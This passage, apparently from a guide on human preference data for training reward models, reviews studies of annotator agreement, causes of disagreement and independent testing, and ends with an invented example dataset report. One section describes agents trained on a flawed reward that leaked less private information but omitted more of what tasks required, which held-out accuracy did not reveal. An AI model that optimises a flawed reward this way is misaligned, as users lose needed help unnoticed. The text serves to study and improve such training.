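A developer who avoids this work by training only on pairs that annotators agree about would discard most of the pairs whose flaws some annotators noticed and keep those whose flaws everyone missed. The evidence that filtering helps is weak even with ordinary noise.

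Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects a reward model, using the summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced range of agreement, and a random sample. They then tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs. The model trained on a range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst.

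They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of four qualities of news summaries. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the model ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | -0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
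| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| A range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor emphasise how well the model trained on a range of agreement judged coherence and relevance. They should have been more concerned about factual consistency, or whether a summary is faithful to its source. The model that best predicted people's choices was much worse on this quality than the one trained on high agreement. It is hard to say why. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the balanced one. Yet the model trained on the random sample had about twice as high a correlation with factual consistency. The gap is therefore probably due more to which pairs were in each set than to agreement itself.

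The researchers suggest generating and labelling the easy, high-agreement pairs automatically so that annotators can concentrate on difficult ones. This would save money, but nobody would read the pairs that seem easy only because annotators all miss the same problem.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) had people compare clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. Training only on labels with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the figure's performance.

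These tasks have a programmed score that doesn't depend on anyone's labels, so the researchers could compare people's labels with synthetic ones calculated from that score. People's labels gave slightly better results after the first round of feedback, when the movements still looked almost random, but worse results after the last round, when the figure was already close to what the task required. For standing, the figure trained on people's labels then averaged 61 percent of the performance possible with the programmed score, compared with 96 percent for synthetic labels. The same could happen with language models if, as they improve, annotators find the differences within pairs harder to see, but these experiments can't establish that.

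### What disagreement contains

Xu and colleagues base their case against treating all disagreement as error on *Diverging Preferences*, a study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025). Zhang and Wang's team obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that annotators clearly diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. The team then read 100 of the diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, more than one of which can apply to the same pair.

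| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
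| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes of disagreement are matters of taste or interpretation, and training annotators more would not remove them without distorting people's preferences. Errors in the responses are the exception. Annotators may have disagreed about those pairs because only some noticed the error, or because they differed on how serious it was. The study started from disagreements, so it doesn't cover errors that everyone missed.

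Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models learn which pairs divide people. They trained one model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. On MultiPref, the two were about equally accurate, at 66.3 and 64.8 percent. On a measure of how well they picked out divided pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored 0.458 and 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every label made the model less confident in general, rather than specifically on the pairs that divided people.

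Their solution is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each response and treats a score difference of less than half a point as a tie. Suppose A's average score is 0.5 higher than B's. If the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 50 percent of annotators will prefer A, 34 percent will call a tie and 16 percent will prefer B. With a standard deviation of 2, the shares are 50, 19 and 31 percent. This model scored 0.615 at picking out divided pairs, and its accuracy of 66.4 percent was no lower. It is a promising way to find disputed pairs without paying for more labels, but nothing in the labels would lead it to flag the pair about the sister, since all five favour A.

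Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, used an AI model to estimate disagreement when a dataset has only one label per pair. They asked Llama-3 70B for ten votes on each pair and turned these into a margin:

margin = |votes for A - 5| / 5

A vote split of 9 to 1 gives a margin of 0.8, and a split of 5 to 5 gives zero. Training subtracts the margin from the difference between the two responses' scores before calculating the penalty, so the reward model has to score the responses further apart when the votes are one-sided.

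For the test, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. Without the margin, the reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several. The margin raised the second correlation to 0.63 and left the first almost unchanged. This is a small gain on 106 pairs, and results got worse on two of the six source datasets.

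If the AI model missed the same flaw as the annotators, the margin would make the error worse. At r = 0, the labels alone produce a score gap of about 2.2 in favour of the flawed response, and the gap grows to about 3.1 if all ten synthetic votes also favour that response. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic votes can misrepresent people, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how. An AI judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs that divided people (73.8 percent) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1 percent). When both responses refused a request and people disagreed about which was better, the judge favoured a refusal that encouraged professional help 77 percent of the time.

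None of these experiments tested whether annotators had all missed the same flaw, and they don't provide a rule for how much agreement to require. It makes more sense to choose labels by the cause of the disagreement. The developer can keep every label on a pair where annotators disagree over length, ask for a new label where an annotator misread the instructions, and send counsellors any pair where one annotator reported a flaw and the others didn't. Counsellors should also see a random sample of the unanimous pairs. Removing annotators also needs care, because leaving out the most inconsistent ones in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

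### Testing the reward model with independent answers

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they held back from training. If those labels came from the same annotators, or from similar people with the same instructions, the test has the same gaps as the training data. A model that recognises the hidden flaw can then score lower than one that doesn't, as in the 1,000-pair example. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the misleading scores more precise.

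PrivacyAlign shows that held-out accuracy can miss a flaw in a reward model. Its three reward models, which were not given the omission labels, predicted 77, 77 and 83 percent of annotators' preferences on held-out pairs. The researchers used them to train three small AI agents. Each agent leaked private information about 28 percentage points less often, but also left out more of what the task needed. Omissions rose from 49 to 60 percent of responses for one agent, from 41 to 59 percent for another and from 53 to 62 percent for the third. Omissions changed much less when the reward came from an AI judge that could read all the annotations for each prompt.

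Annotators had reported omissions, but the researchers chose not to use those labels, so this was not a case of annotators all missing the same problem. AI judges, which make mistakes, also measured the omissions. Still, the reward model was trained as if annotators had never noticed omissions, and its accuracy did not reveal this.

A public benchmark is an independent test only for the categories it covers. Among the reward models Liu and colleagues compare are an older model and its successor of the same size. They score 93.1 and 93.7 percent on RewardBench, which was the standard test for years, so they would look equally good to anyone who checked only that benchmark. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore style and notice small changes in content, they score 64.7 and 82.6 percent. The two differ in both base model and training data, so the comparison can't show what caused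 the improvement.

A developer can test whether the reward model penalises unsupported claims by giving it seeded pairs, in which one version of a response contains a planted claim, and counting how often it scores the clean version higher. Different people should write these pairs and the examples used to retrain annotators, or the model may pass only because the phrasing is familiar. Counsellors can also label a random sample of the pairs on which annotators all agreed, which might reveal a kind of flaw that the seeded pairs don't cover.

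Testing the finished language model is also worthwhile, because PrivacyAlign's omissions became obvious only in what the trained agents wrote. The best evidence would be outcomes, such as whether people who sent the farewell message were glad months later that they had. This evidence would be slow and intrusive to collect, but it could reveal harms that nobody has listed.

Even a measure that doesn't depend on annotators can be incomplete. In the control tasks, figures that learned to walk from people's labels averaged 80 percent of the possible performance late in training, but in the example Metcalf and colleagues show, the figure is running, with both feet off the ground.

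### An example report

This report is for the imaginary family advice dataset, and all the figures are invented. The intervals are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Target | Which response adults in the United Kingdom who have asked an AI assistant for personal advice would rather receive, once they have noticed the listed merits and flaws. |
| Data and annotators | 1,000 pairs, with three labels for each from a pool of 60 annotators. Men over 55 were seven percentage points below their quota. |
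| Agreement on the main question | Annotators agreed with each other on 76 percent of pairs and repeated their own choices on 88 percent. They probably hold different settled opinions on about 16 percent of pairs, and these labels stay in the data. |

One annotator judged each seeded response. There were 50 flawed and 50 clean responses for each category tested.

| Category | Share of responses flagged | Agreement | Agreement on positive cases | Seeded flaws recognised | Clean responses flagged |
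|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 6% | 94% | 50% | 31 of 50 (48 to 74%) | 2 of 50 |
| Unsupported claims about other people | 2% | 97% | 25% | 4 of 50 (3 to 19%) | 0 of 50 |
| Advice that is hard to undo | 10% | 90% | 50% | 33 of 50 (52 to 78%) | 2 of 50 |
| Overlooked signs of danger | 3% | 96% | 33% | 27 of 50 (40 to 67%) | 1 of 50 |
| Failure to do what the user asked | 12% | 93% | 71% | Not tested | Not tested |
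| Unkind tone | 5% | 92% | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Failure to ask for missing information (added after interviews) | 31% | 70% | 52% | Not tested | Not tested |

Unsupported claims had the highest agreement and the lowest recognition, so most of the changes concern them.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Interviews | None of twelve annotators mentioned unsupported claims unprompted, and seven noticed one after seeing a contrasting response. Four said a response should have asked for more information. The panel added this as a category and ordered new labels for 200 pairs. |
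| Change to the instructions | A reworded question and two examples raised recognition of unsupported claims to 24 of 50 new seeded responses (35 to 61%), but annotators also flagged 7 of 50 clean ones. Two counsellors therefore judged this category in all 2,000 responses. |
| Change to the labels | The counsellors found 150 pairs in which only one response had an unsupported claim. Annotators reconsidered 360 of their labels on these pairs after reading notes on both responses, and changed 137 (38 percent). Notes about trivial details changed 8 of the other 90 labels (9 percent). Among the 360, the share favouring the flawed response fell from 66 to 41 percent. The dataset includes the original and revised labels. |
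| Independent test of the reward model | A family mediator from outside the project wrote 100 new seeded pairs. The reward model scored the clean version higher in 38 of them (29 to 48%) after training on the original labels, and in 71 (61 to 79%) after training on the revised ones. Its accuracy on held-out original labels fell from 74.1 to 72.8 percent. |
| Still to correct | Annotators missed nearly half of the seeded signs of danger. Until counsellors have checked this category, nobody should use the labels to train an assistant for people who may be at risk of violence. |
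| Categories left untested | There are no seeded pairs yet for failure to do what the user asked, unkind tone or failure to ask for missing information. Nobody has checked whether responses encourage users to rely on the assistant instead of friends, or whether annotators notice flaws that develop over several messages. A flaw that neither the counsellors nor the mediator can recognise would also have escaped every test here. |
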